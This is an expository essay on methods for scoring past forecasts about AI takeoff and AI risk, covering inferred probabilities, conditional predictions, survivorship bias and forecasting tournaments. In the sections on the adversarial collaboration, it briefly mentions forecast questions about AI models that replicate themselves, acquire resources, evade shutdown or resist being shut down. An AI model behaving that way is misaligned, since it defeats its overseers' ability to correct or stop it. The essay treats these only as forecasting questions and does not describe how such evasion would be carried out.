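Stastny and Lehner (2018) ran the larger test of a common question list in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports by expert analysts in US intelligence agencies and posted them as questions on an internal prediction market, where the agencies' employees traded on the outcomes with points instead of money. Meanwhile, five experienced analysts who hadn't written the reports read them and inferred probabilities for the questions, though only two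 or three of them covered most questions.

The market was more accurate, with an average absolute error of 0.302, against 0.416 for the probabilities inferred from the reports. It had fresher information, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. Readers who took current events into account still had an error of 0.394, and the market's lead was smaller when more time passed between a report and its questions.

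For anyone scoring essays, the quality of the inferred probabilities matters more than who won. On 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers, the readers' probabilities differed by 0.5 or more. The readers were professionals, and teams of analysts from several agencies had agreed on the reports. Calibration was also far worse than in 2012. Only eight of the 24 events that readers put between 60% and 80% happened.

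Converting the passages into precise questions could have caused part of the error, but questions that kept close to the reports' own language did no better. Stastny and Lehner give an invented example in which a passage about a risk of "widespread internal violence" becomes a question about whether two groups will suffer at least 100 deaths in a single week. A reader alarmed by the passage may give that question a high probability, although a year of smaller clashes would fit the passage and not meet the question's threshold. The 28 questions left in language close to the reports' own had an error of 0.427, against 0.412 for the precise ones. Stastny and Lehner suspect that the events were simply hard to forecast.

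### Whose probability is it?

Each reader in that study gave a personal probability for the event just before reading the report. Mandel thought it implausible that people could then set their own number aside. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (2019), he reanalysed the data and found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' personal and inferred probabilities. Readers whose personal forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports. The personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with a Brier score of 0.194 against 0.188, while the forecasts inferred from the reports scored worse, at 0.252. In his view, the study had largely compared the market with five readers' opinions.

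In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) answered that we should expect readers' personal probabilities to correlate with the ones they infer, even without bias. If someone forecast Toronto's temperature for each month of the year and then copied out a weather site's forecasts, the two lists would agree closely because both have warm summers, even though the copying was unbiased. To isolate the bias, they compared the correlation between a reader's personal and inferred numbers (0.43 on average) with the correlation between one reader's personal numbers and another reader's inferred ones (0.26). They roughly estimated that the readers' own opinions account for about 12% of the variation in the inferred probabilities.

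Lehner and Stastny are right about the correlation, and 12% is probably nearer the truth than Mandel's picture. But that is little reassurance for someone scoring AI claims. The readers in 2018 were mostly judging events whose outcomes were still open. In an audit of old claims, readers already know what happened, so any effect of their beliefs on how they read a claim becomes hindsight bias. People who read about takeoff also tend to have a side, which was presumably less true of analysts reading about a foreign militia.

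### A slow-takeoff sentence worked through

Suppose an essay published in 2020 said, "Long before AI becomes dangerous, companies will probably be putting serious effort into alignment." This sentence is invented, though it condenses what some alignment researchers expected. The numbers that readers assign to it and the outcomes in this example are also invented.

The scorer adds two entries to the list of events. The first is that companies will put serious effort into alignment. The second is that they will do so long before AI becomes dangerous, which stays on the list as unresolved because nobody can check it until AI has become dangerous. The sentence has no date, so the scorer sets one, the end of 2025, and asks four readers what probability the essay conveys for the first entry. They say 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.45, for an average of 0.65. This spread is plausible, since *Probing neural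 language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces survey results in which the median for "probably" is 70%, with a spread of about 13 points. The reader who said 0.45 thought the essay gave no reason to expect the effort by 2025 in particular.

Two raters see the statement "Companies were putting serious effort into alignment by the end of 2025." One counts the people on safety teams and says yes, while the other compares that number with the companies' total research staff and says no. Under the 2012 rules, the claim goes unscored, like the one about Turkey.

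The scorer can still score a vague forecast by writing precise rules first and then asking readers what the essay implies about each, as Stastny and Lehner did. The scorer does the same with a second essay, by a fast-takeoff author who wrote that industry wouldn't take alignment seriously until too late.

| Rule for "serious effort" by the end of 2025 | Slow-takeoff essay, four readers | Average | Fast-takeoff essay, average | Outcome |
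|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one company has 50 people working full-time on alignment | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 | Happened |
| Each of the three largest developers gives a tenth of its research staff to alignment | 0.55, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Did not happen |

Under the loose rule, the slow-takeoff essay gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.85 and the fast-takeoff essay gave it 0.60, so the slow view scores half a bit higher. Under the strict rule, the probabilities were 0.65 and 0.90, so the fast view scores about half a bit higher. Using a different reader's numbers for the slow-takeoff essay changes the size of these gaps, from under a tenth of a bit to a full bit under the strict rule, but only the choice of rule affects which view scores higher. Arguments about what "probably" meant may therefore matter less than those about what "serious effort" meant.

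Readers have to give a separate probability for each rule. If the scorer had reused the original 0.65 for the strict rule, the essay's Brier score under that rule would have been 0.42 instead of 0.12, penalizing it heavily for a claim that readers hardly found in it.

### Rules for an audit of AI claims

The 2012 protocol excluded any forecast that depended on another event, and readers could also decline a question if they thought the event was conditional. Applying this rule to takeoff essays would discard a large part of them, since so much of the argument has the form "if takeoff is slow, governments will have time". Deleting the "if" is worse, because it turns a conditional forecast into an unconditional one. The scorer should list each event with its condition and give the condition its own resolution criterion.

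The scorer should also fix the rules before anyone collects outcomes. In the 2018 study, reviewers from the organization that had produced each report checked the questions and the resolution language, and could edit them, before the market opened. For old AI claims, it is too late to write rules before the events, but the scorer can still write them before looking anything up, publish them, and invite the author and a known opponent to object. An objection is easy to address at that stage, but one made after the results are out looks like an attempt to change the rules to get a different result. The rules should include deadlines, because a scorer who supplies a missing date can strongly influence the result, and they should say what happens when raters disagree.

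It should also say how the scorer will combine the readers' numbers. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) studies a related problem, in which forecasters honestly hold a range, such as a 50% to 70% chance of rain. Earlier work had shown that no fixed scoring rule can reliably give them an incentive to report the range truthfully. The paper's solution is for the person who will use the forecast to disclose beforehand something about how they will reduce the range to a decision, for example by averaging or by assuming the worst. Someone who wrote an essay in 2018 can't game a score invented later, but the scorer can, because a scorer who has seen the outcome can easily find a reason to prefer the median reader to the average one.

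Settling on one interpretation doesn't make it right, so the scorer should calculate the score under every reasonable reading. A reading can fairly be called reasonable if at least one reader who didn't know the outcome, or someone replying to the essay at the time, took the text that way. Two rules, two deadlines and three probabilities (the lowest, average and highest that readers assigned) already make twelve scores for one sentence, so it is usually enough to give the range and say which choice changes the score most. If the slow view beats the fast view under some readings and loses under others, the claim doesn't distinguish between the two views, and the scorer should say so rather than pick the middle value.

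The readers should come from both sides of the takeoff debate and from outside it. They should read the essay without its author's name where feasible, and give their own probabilities only after the ones they infer from the essay, as the last group did in 2012. To check whether a small panel is unusually generous, a scorer can use Kucharski's *CAPphrase*, which published the answers of over 5,000 people who put numbers on 19 common phrases. Language models have advantages as substitutes, since they interpret probability words much as people do, and a model whose training data ended before the events has no information about how they turned out. But *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes earlier work in which the models' prior beliefs about a statement distorted their readings substantially more than people's beliefs do.

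### Scoring the text rather than the author

The resulting number may be one the author never had in mind. Lehner and Stastny accept this. They point out that an analyst who writes "fair chance" may have meant nothing more exact, and that if the analyst did have a number in mind, it isn't clear why a report should get credit for something it doesn't contain. They scored the reports as readers understood them.

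Scoring the probabilities that readers infer from a forecast's wording is a sensible way to judge how far to rely on published essays, because readers act on what they understand. It is a poor measure of the author's judgment. A writer with good instincts and careless prose will score badly, as will one who habitually writes "will" where a more cautious writer with identical beliefs writes "will probably". Numbers that the author gave elsewhere before the outcome, in a comment thread or on a forecasting site, are better evidence of the author's beliefs and should replace the readers' guesses in any score meant to assess the author.

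Essays on takeoff often describe a scenario to explore what would follow from it, without forecasting that it will happen. Readers who must assign a probability will do so anyway. Stastny and Lehner treat widely scattered readings as evidence that a report made no meaningful forecast. A scorer can turn this into a rule by deciding in advance to record a claim as "no forecast made" if its readers' probabilities differ by 0.5 or more. This rule would have removed about a quarter of the questions with more than one reader in their study, and would probably remove a larger share of the claims in speculative essays about AI.

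## Predictions that hold only if something else happens

Most strategic expectations are conditional predictions. For example, writers mostly claimed that governments would have time to respond to AI if takeoff was slow. Even forecasters who gave numbers, as some did in 2020 for warning shots, attached conditions. There is good reason to treat such a claim as void when its condition fails, but this rule also gives authors several ways to avoid being scored.

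### Two meanings of "if"

In logic, "if takeoff is slow, governments will have time" is false only when takeoff is slow and governments don't have time. If takeoff is fast, the sentence is automatically true, and so is "if takeoff is slow, every government will collapse within a week."

A forecaster normally means a conditional probability, the chance of the event X among only those cases in which the condition S occurs:

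P(X given S) = P(S and X) / P(S)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that takeoff is slow, and that governments would have time to respond in only 40% of slow takeoffs. Read as a logical statement, "if takeoff is slow, governments will have time to respond" is false only when takeoff is slow and governments run out of time, which has a 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% chance. This person should therefore be 82% confident that the statement is true, even though they think governments would probably run out of time in a slow takeoff. Counting such claims as right whenever the condition fails would reward authors for choosing unlikely conditions.

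The usual solution, borrowed from betting, is to cancel a forecast if its condition fails. Imagine a ticket that costs c and pays 1 if takeoff is slow (S) and governments have time (X), and nothing if takeoff is slow and they don't. If takeoff is fast, the buyer gets a refund. The buyer's expected gain is P(S) × (P(X given S) − c), which is zero when the price equals the conditional probability. Cancelling a forecast likewise multiplies its expected Brier score by P(S), so forecasters still get their lowest expected score by stating their true conditional belief.

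Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes the forecasting site's format for conditional questions. Each pair asks how likely an event is if another event happens, and how likely it is if the other event doesn't.

Cancelling a conditional prediction when its condition doesn't occur gives forecasters little reason to be careful about unlikely conditions. Under the Brier score, a forecaster whose conditional probability is wrong by 50 percentage points expects an added penalty of 0.25 × P(S), where P(S) is the probability that the condition occurs. If that probability is 1%, the expected penalty is only 0.0025.

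### When the condition is vague

A takeoff that is slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition can be moderate by Bostrom's. A forecaster who writes only "if takeoff is slow" can therefore wait for the result, then choose a definition that makes the condition true if the prediction succeeded and false if it failed.

To make a conditional prediction scorable, the scorer can give its condition one to three resolution criteria, such as a level of AI revenue by a given year or a minimum number of years between two stages of automation. The scorer then grades the prediction under each criterion and reports any case where it succeeds under one but is cancelled under another because the condition was not met.

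### When someone judges the condition afterwards

People will probably decide whether takeoff was slow after seeing how it went. If governments failed to act in time, people will be tempted to conclude that takeoff was fast. Some definitions make this unavoidable. If "slow takeoff" means takeoff that leaves institutions time to react, then the prediction "if takeoff is slow, governments will have time" is true by definition.

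Suppose an author makes twenty claims at 70%, all conditional on slow takeoff, and ten come true. If the author then decides that takeoff wasn't slow in six of the ten failures, the record becomes ten out of fourteen, or 71%, which looks almost perfectly calibrated.

To prevent this, the scorer should set a date for judging the condition, before the event's deadline where possible, and have people who aren't judging the event do it. These people will hear the news about public events anyway, so a numerical criterion that leaves them little discretion is safer than trusting them to be impartial. They should also apply a single ruling to every claim that shares the condition, including claims by the author's opponents. In the example, this would leave either ten successes out of twenty or nothing to score.

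### When the condition never occurs

Many claims concern a stage of AI development that hasn't arrived, such as the period after AI can do most research. Unless such a claim sets a deadline for reaching that stage, it can stay open indefinitely without its author being proved wrong. A deadline at least lets the scorer cancel the claim if the stage hasn't arrived by then.

When a claim is cancelled because its condition didn't occur, the forecast of the condition should still be scored separately. The scorer should ask for the probability that the condition will occur by the deadline, or have readers infer one from the text. Suppose an author gives an 80% chance to each of five independent conditions, and none occurs. All five conditional claims are void, but if the author's probabilities were right, the chance of this was about one in 3,000. The author's logarithmic score on the conditions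 is 11.6 bits, compared with 5 for someone who said 50% each time (lower is better).

Some authors analyze slow takeoff without expecting it, so a long essay about the scenario is weak evidence that its author thinks it likely.

Earlier events can show whether a condition is getting closer to being met. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* quotes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of questions that give early signs of which future is emerging. For takeoff, the questions might cover AI revenue or the share of research that AI does. The answers would help to score a forecast of slow takeoff, but they wouldn't show whether governments will have time to respond if it comes. A few years without such signs are also weak evidence about a condition that its author expected to take decades.

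### Two forecasters and one event

Suppose Nora and Tom forecast whether any government will block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by the end of 2030. Their numbers are invented.

| | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is slow | 80% | 30% |
| A government blocks a release, if takeoff is slow | 70% | 50% |
| A government blocks a release, if takeoff is fast | 20% | 10% |
| A government blocks a release, overall | 60% | 22% |
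| Takeoff is slow, once a government has blocked a release | 93% | 68% |

Each overall figure is the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the chance of each condition. For Nora, this is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

Suppose a government then blocks a release. Both forecasters should become more confident that takeoff is slow, because both thought this event more likely in a slow takeoff. Nora's new probability is 0.56 / 0.60, or 93%, and Tom's is 0.15 / 0.22, or 68%. Tom's probability rises more because he thought the event five times as likely in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, while Nora thought it 3.5 times as likely. If Tom had given the event a 30% chance in both cases, his probability of slow takeoff would not have changed.

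Nora also gains 1.4 bits on Tom, because she gave the event 60% and he gave it 22%. This doesn't show whether she was better at forecasting takeoff or at forecasting governments, because that depends on how takeoff turns out.

- If takeoff proves slow, Nora gains 1.4 bits for her forecast of takeoff and 0.5 bits for her forecast of what governments would do in a slow one. She finishes 1.9 bits ahead.
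- If takeoff proves fast, Tom gains 1.8 bits for his forecast of takeoff. Nora recovers one bit, because she gave the event 20% under fast takeoff and he gave it 10%. Tom finishes 0.8 bits ahead.

If a scorer cancelled the "if slow" forecasts after a fast takeoff and scored nothing else, they would miss Nora's largest mistake. Logarithmic scores work well here because the score for the condition and the score for the event given the condition add up to the score for both together, which isn't true of Brier scores.

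Most essays on takeoff give only one of the first three numbers in Nora's column, the chance of the event if takeoff is slow, which isn't enough to work out what the event implies about takeoff. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a forum essay, suggests borrowing another person's breakdown of a question and filling it in with one's own probabilities. A scorer could ask authors on both sides to fill in the same table, preferably before the event.

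### What sceptics said would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has collected the most detailed conditional forecasts about AI risk. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their views. Eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI took part (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

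The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and raised their estimate from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours and lowered theirs from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

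Participants also forecast 37 possible cruxes, almost all due to resolve by 2030, and said how each would change their forecast for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked these by value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer, given how likely each answer is. The sceptics' top question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030. Next came whether top superforecasters would expect a technology capable of causing human extinction to exist by 2100, and whether AI would swing a democratic election on its own initiative. The concerned group's top question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Of the questions due by 2030, its top one was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, followed by whether major powers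 would go to war. On the questions due by 2030, both groups expected to learn most from people like themselves changing their minds, and the median sceptic would not have changed their forecast in response to the alignment researchers.

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities (then called ARC Evals), or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in realistic conditions. A forum post says that sceptics would move from 0.1% to 1% if an AI were found able to replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues do report these medians, but the post leaves out the need to acquire resources, and several other details weaken the claim:

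- The median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance.
- Participants had already answered almost the same question in about ten minutes, before spending an hour on it. In that version, the median sceptic's risk estimate after such a finding was only 0.25%.
- Group medians can hide what individuals said. One sceptic, under the alias Flint, would have moved from 1.1% to 1.3%.

A sceptic who gives an outcome a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect, with more than 10% probability, an event that would raise that estimate to 1%, because the estimate should then already be above 0.1%. The same check works on any author who lists events that would change their mind. The probability they give each event can't exceed their current estimate divided by their estimate after the event.

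The finding would also settle less of the argument than the tenfold rise suggests. The median concerned participant put the risk at 25% and would not have changed that forecast if the finding occurred. Some in that group thought it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others thought it would show that the tests were working. If the finding didn't occur, the median concerned participant would drop to about 22.8%. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned group lowering its forecasts when no such evidence appears. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

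### How far to trust conditional forecasts

Rosenberg and colleagues say there is little evidence on whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate or well calibrated, and some of their results are discouraging. One question asked about two AI disasters within three years of each other, the second much worse than the first. In a ten-minute forecast, the concerned group's median estimate of existential risk if this happened was 37%, well above their starting point. After an hour's thought, the median was 17%, below their starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Scorers would have drawn opposite conclusions about the group depending on which forecast they had.

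Participants could also be wrong about how their own estimates would change. The concerned group mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three members lowered theirs during the project, citing growing attention from politicians and the public. A statement such as "this would change my mind" is better treated as a forecast about the speaker's own views, which a scorer can check by asking the person again after the event.

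People can also picture the same condition differently. If the condition is that an AI resists being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine it defying governments, while a sceptic may imagine a trivial case that technically meets the criterion. Their estimates would then differ even if they would react the same way to any particular event. More precise criteria reduce this problem but don't remove it.

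A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a condition holds, not the condition's effect on that outcome. Someone might believe that strict AI regulation in the United States reduces danger and still expect more danger in a world that has it, because governments tend to act when there is something to worry about. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, most participants appear to have answered this way, taking into account everything the condition would reveal about the world. Slow takeoff raises the same difficulty. It might give governments time, or it might be more common in worlds where governments were already restraining developers. A correct conditional forecast doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it gives little support for trying to slow takeoff down.

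### Conditional trees

In FRI's other project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better conditions. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, in interviews, which events would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases only if an earlier event had happened, so the answers formed a tree of conditions. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with written resolution criteria, and eight superforecasters judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

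One question turns a vague fear, that AI systems might take over the administration of a country, into specific criteria. It resolves yes if, by 2030, any of several things happens in some country, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for more than a year. The thresholds are debatable, but they would be hard to change after the event.

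McCaslin and colleagues then compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the superforecasters rated those from the interviews nine times more informative on average. The advantage for later dates was similar but not statistically significant. The popular questions were easy to beat because most weren't written to learn about extinction. The ratings also measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, and the first project gives some reason to doubt such expectations. FRI has put four of the questions on Metaculus, where anyone can forecast them and the chance of near-extinction by 2100 under each answer (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024).

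The method takes a lot of work, but a scorer of old essays can use a simpler version. For each strategic expectation, the scorer writes down the condition, one or two earlier signs of it, and the event itself, then asks what the essay implies at each step.

### Claims about what comes before a catastrophe

Some predictions are about what happens before a catastrophe, such as "there will be warning shots before AI kills everyone." This can be graded only if someone is left alive, and warning shots may affect who survives.

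In a hypothetical set of 100 histories in which dangerous AI arrives, a warning shot comes first in 60, and people survive in 50 of those. People survive in only 10 of the 40 histories without a warning. Predictions can be graded only in the 60 histories where people survive, and 50 of those (83%) had a warning. Of the 40 histories that end in catastrophe, only 10 (25%) had one. The claim that a warning shot precedes catastrophe would therefore look reliable to graders, even though it was false in most of the catastrophes.

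Forecasts of extinction itself have a worse problem. If only survivors can score them, someone who believes the chance is q and reports p has an expected Brier score of (1 − q) × p². Lower scores are better, so the best report is zero, whatever q is. Cancelling a forecast was harmless earlier because the condition was separate from the event being forecast. Extinction determines whether anyone scores the forecast, so predicting a higher chance of it can only worsen a forecaster's score.

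Written rules can define how to score a prediction if humans go extinct, but no one would be left to apply them. In the adversarial collaboration, AI counted as the cause of a catastrophe only if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed so, and the panel would presumably not have survived. Under the rules of a question about economic growth, if humans went extinct, the scorer was to assume that one person of working age was still alive and producing one good.

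A better approach is to compare the probabilities each side gives on the condition that people survive. Suppose a slow-takeoff author gives warning shots 80% overall and 90% if people survive, while a fast-takeoff author gives them 30% overall and 60% if people survive. A warning shot then favors the slow view by 1.4 bits under the overall probabilities, but by only 0.6 bits under the survival probabilities, which are the ones that apply to living graders. Survival might itself be evidence for the slow view, if that view made survival more likely, though philosophers disagree about whether people can treat their own survival as ordinary evidence. For claims about 2023 to 2026, the correction is small unless a view gave a substantial chance that everyone would be dead by now.

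## What a window of four years can show

A claim about AI made at the end of 2022 has had nearly four years to come true or fail. This period is its observation window. Most strategic expectations concern a longer period, or no particular period, so a scorer will often find that the predicted event hasn't happened yet. This is usually weak evidence against the claim, though critics tend to call it a failure and supporters tend to say it means nothing. How weak it is depends on how the author spread the probability over the years.

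### Four quiet years

Suppose two forecasters wrote at the end of 2022 about the same well-defined AI accident. Forecaster A gave it a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2037, and forecaster B gave it 20%. To work out what this implied about the first four years, assume for now that each of them saw the same chance, h, in every year. The probability of at least one accident in T years is then

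P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) illustrate this formula in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* with a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. In our example, A's 60% over 15 years comes to 5.9% a year, and B's 20% comes to 1.5%.

A therefore gave a probability of about 0.78 to four years without the accident, and B gave about 0.94. If the accident has not happened by the end of 2026, B outscores A by log₂(0.94 / 0.78), or about 0.27 bits. If it has, A outscores B by about 1.9 bits, because A gave it a probability of 0.22 and B gave it 0.06.

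The two gains differ because both forecasters expected a quiet start, so four quiet years do little to separate them. A gave that outcome 78%, so even someone certain that nothing would happen would have gained only 0.35 bits on A. Both thought an early accident unlikely, but A gave it nearly four times the probability that B did. A reader who began with equal trust in the two should give B about 55% after four quiet years, and A about 79% after an accident.

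The nuclear war forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected in 1997 have the same pattern. Specialists in nuclear proliferation put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the other respondents put it at 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better by an average of about 0.17 bits across the 10-year and 25-year questions. When the researchers rescored the same answers as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists scored worse by about 0.84 bits.

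A quiet window counts for even less when the deadline is further away. If A and B had given their 60% and 20% over 50 years, four quiet years would have given B an advantage of 0.08 bits. Without a deadline, those years count for nothing, because a writer who says only that an accident "will" happen has given no probability for the first four years. A scorer who supplies the missing date therefore also decides how much the quiet years count.

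A's forecast should also change as the years pass. If A still believes the yearly chance is 5.9%, the probability of an accident is now 49% by the end of 2037 and 60% by the end of 2041. A can fairly publish the new date as long as the old forecast stays on the record. But if A keeps forecasting 60% by 2037, A has raised the yearly chance to 8% without saying so.

A may also have been unsure of the yearly chance, in which case the quiet years should lower A's estimate of it. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies this reasoning to the arrival of AGI. Its basic model treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and each failed year reduces the estimate (Epoch AI, *Grokking Semi-informative Priors*). In one simple version, a 6% chance in the first year falls to 4.8% after four failures.

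### When the chance rises with capability

Most people who expect slow takeoff think the chance of a serious accident will rise as systems become more capable and more people use them. Davidson considers a related change in forecasting AGI, which is to count trials in researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years, so that a year with more of either contains more trials. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, but other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

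In the example, B gains one bit if all 15 years are quiet, since B gave that outcome 80% and A gave it 40%. How the risk is spread over those years affects only how much of that bit B gains in the first four. The table keeps the forecasts of 60% and 20% and varies how the risk is spread.

| Yearly chance | A's probability of four quiet years | B's probability of four quiet years | B's gain if they are quiet | A's gain if the accident happens |
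|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.27 bits | 1.9 bits |
| Doubles every three years | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.05 bits | 2.0 bits |
| Halves every three years | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.62 bits | 1.7 bits |

In the second row, A's yearly chance climbs from 0.8% in the first year to about 18% in the fifteenth, so four quiet years are almost exactly what A expected. The third row suits someone who expects more accidents while companies are still careless and fewer once governments have stepped in. The same four quiet years count as twelve times as much evidence for B in the third row as in the second.

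The two forecasters may expect the risk to change differently over time. If A thinks it doubles every three years and B thinks it is constant, A gave a probability of 0.96 to four years without the accident, and B gave 0.94. If those years pass without it, A gains slightly on B, even though A's overall probability for the accident was three times B's. An accident in the first four years would favor B by about 0.4 bits.

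An author whose predicted accident hasn't happened will naturally remember having expected the risk to rise, and may be right, while a critic will prefer a constant chance. The scorer should therefore decide how the chance changes over time before looking at the outcome, using whatever the text says about timing. If the text doesn't mention timing, the readers who infer probabilities from it can estimate the chance it gave to the window itself. This is safer than converting a long-range number with the formula. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years gave lower chances for 10 and 25 years than a constant yearly chance implies. Converting such a person's 25-year forecast back would understate the chance they gave to the first five years.

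If the text ties the risk to capability, the scorer can measure the window in capability too. An author might have expected a certain number of accidents by the time AI systems could do a particular job. If systems can do that job after four years instead of fifteen, the window is over, and a lack of accidents counts fully against the claim.

### Ten claims from one worldview

B would need about sixteen independent claims like this one, with no event observed for any of them, to look twenty times more credible than A. Claims in a single essay are rarely independent.

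Suppose a writer in 2018 was 80% sure that companies would release powerful chatbots to the public, and a rival was 50% sure. The writer made ten predictions that would all come true if this happened and all fail if it didn't, such as that students would cheat with chatbots and that some chatbots would insult their users. When the release happens, the writer gains 0.68 bits over the rival on each prediction. Adding up all ten gives 6.8 bits, which makes the writer look 110 times more credible than the rival. But the two disagreed only about the release, and the writer was 1.6 times as confident in it, so the evidence amounts to only 0.68 bits.

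Dependence can also make failures look worse than they are. In the earlier example, the author gave 80% to each of five conditions, and all five failed. The chance of that was one in 3,000 only because the conditions were independent. If all five had depended on one underlying event, the chance would have been one in five.

Most claims overlap only partly. If every pair among n claims has the same correlation r, the share that comes true varies as much as it would for n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent claims. Ten claims are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and about 3.6 if it is 0.2. Nobody can measure these correlations for a handful of old essays, so the scorer needs a cruder method. Before checking any outcomes, the scorer groups the claims by the assumption they rest on. The scorer then averages the scores within each group and reports the number of groups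 along with the number of claims. Claims by different authors may belong in the same group, because people who wrote about takeoff on the same forums had read the same arguments.

### How rarely old forecasts can be scored

Other fields have a longer record of old forecasts, but not much of it is usable. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which could be true or false depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

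Even precise forecasts were sometimes hard to check. One from 1967 gave the US population aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources available to check it disagreed, and one of them counted people from age 15. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Muehlhauser knew of Lehner and colleagues' method for inferring probabilities from words, but wanted to see more validation before relying on it. There was usually no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with either, so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been a hard one. As far as he could tell, the people who made or funded even the best-known long-range studies had never checked the forecasts in them.

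Open Philanthropy had commissioned its own study, with a target of at least 400 long-range forecasts. The evaluators treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. They therefore marked a 1975 forecast of what the network of deep-space communication stations would look like in 1985 as wrong by 13 years, because the network had already looked like that in 1972. Claims that something would not happen, such as that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, didn't fit this scheme, yet many of them received a timing error of zero. Scoring the fast view of takeoff raises the same problem, because much of that view consists of claims that nothing visible will happen first.

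The study by Tetlock and colleagues avoids many of these faults. In 1988 and 1997 they asked which countries would become declared nuclear powers, and in 1997 also whose borders would change, over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the other respondents, but specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers chose slow-moving subjects on which forecasters had a fair chance of success. They could not score the last answers until 2022.

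### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to collect forecasts that people could check along the way. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast the answers to 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some of which would resolve within a few years and others much later. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

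By mid-2025, 38 of the questions (22%) had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress. They had forecast how well AI systems would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and when one would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, reached in July 2025, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%.

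The experts gained about 6 bits on the superforecasters in total over the four questions. If the questions were independent, this would make the experts' view about 65 times more credible. But all four depended heavily on how fast AI systems would improve in general, so together they probably carry closer to the weight of one or two questions.

The choice of subject also affects which group looks more accurate. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology too, and there both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts look like the better forecasters on the AI questions alone, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

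Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that always forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the institute, this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Like forecaster B, the no-change rule has a small advantage in most short windows but would lose heavily when an unlikely event finally happened.

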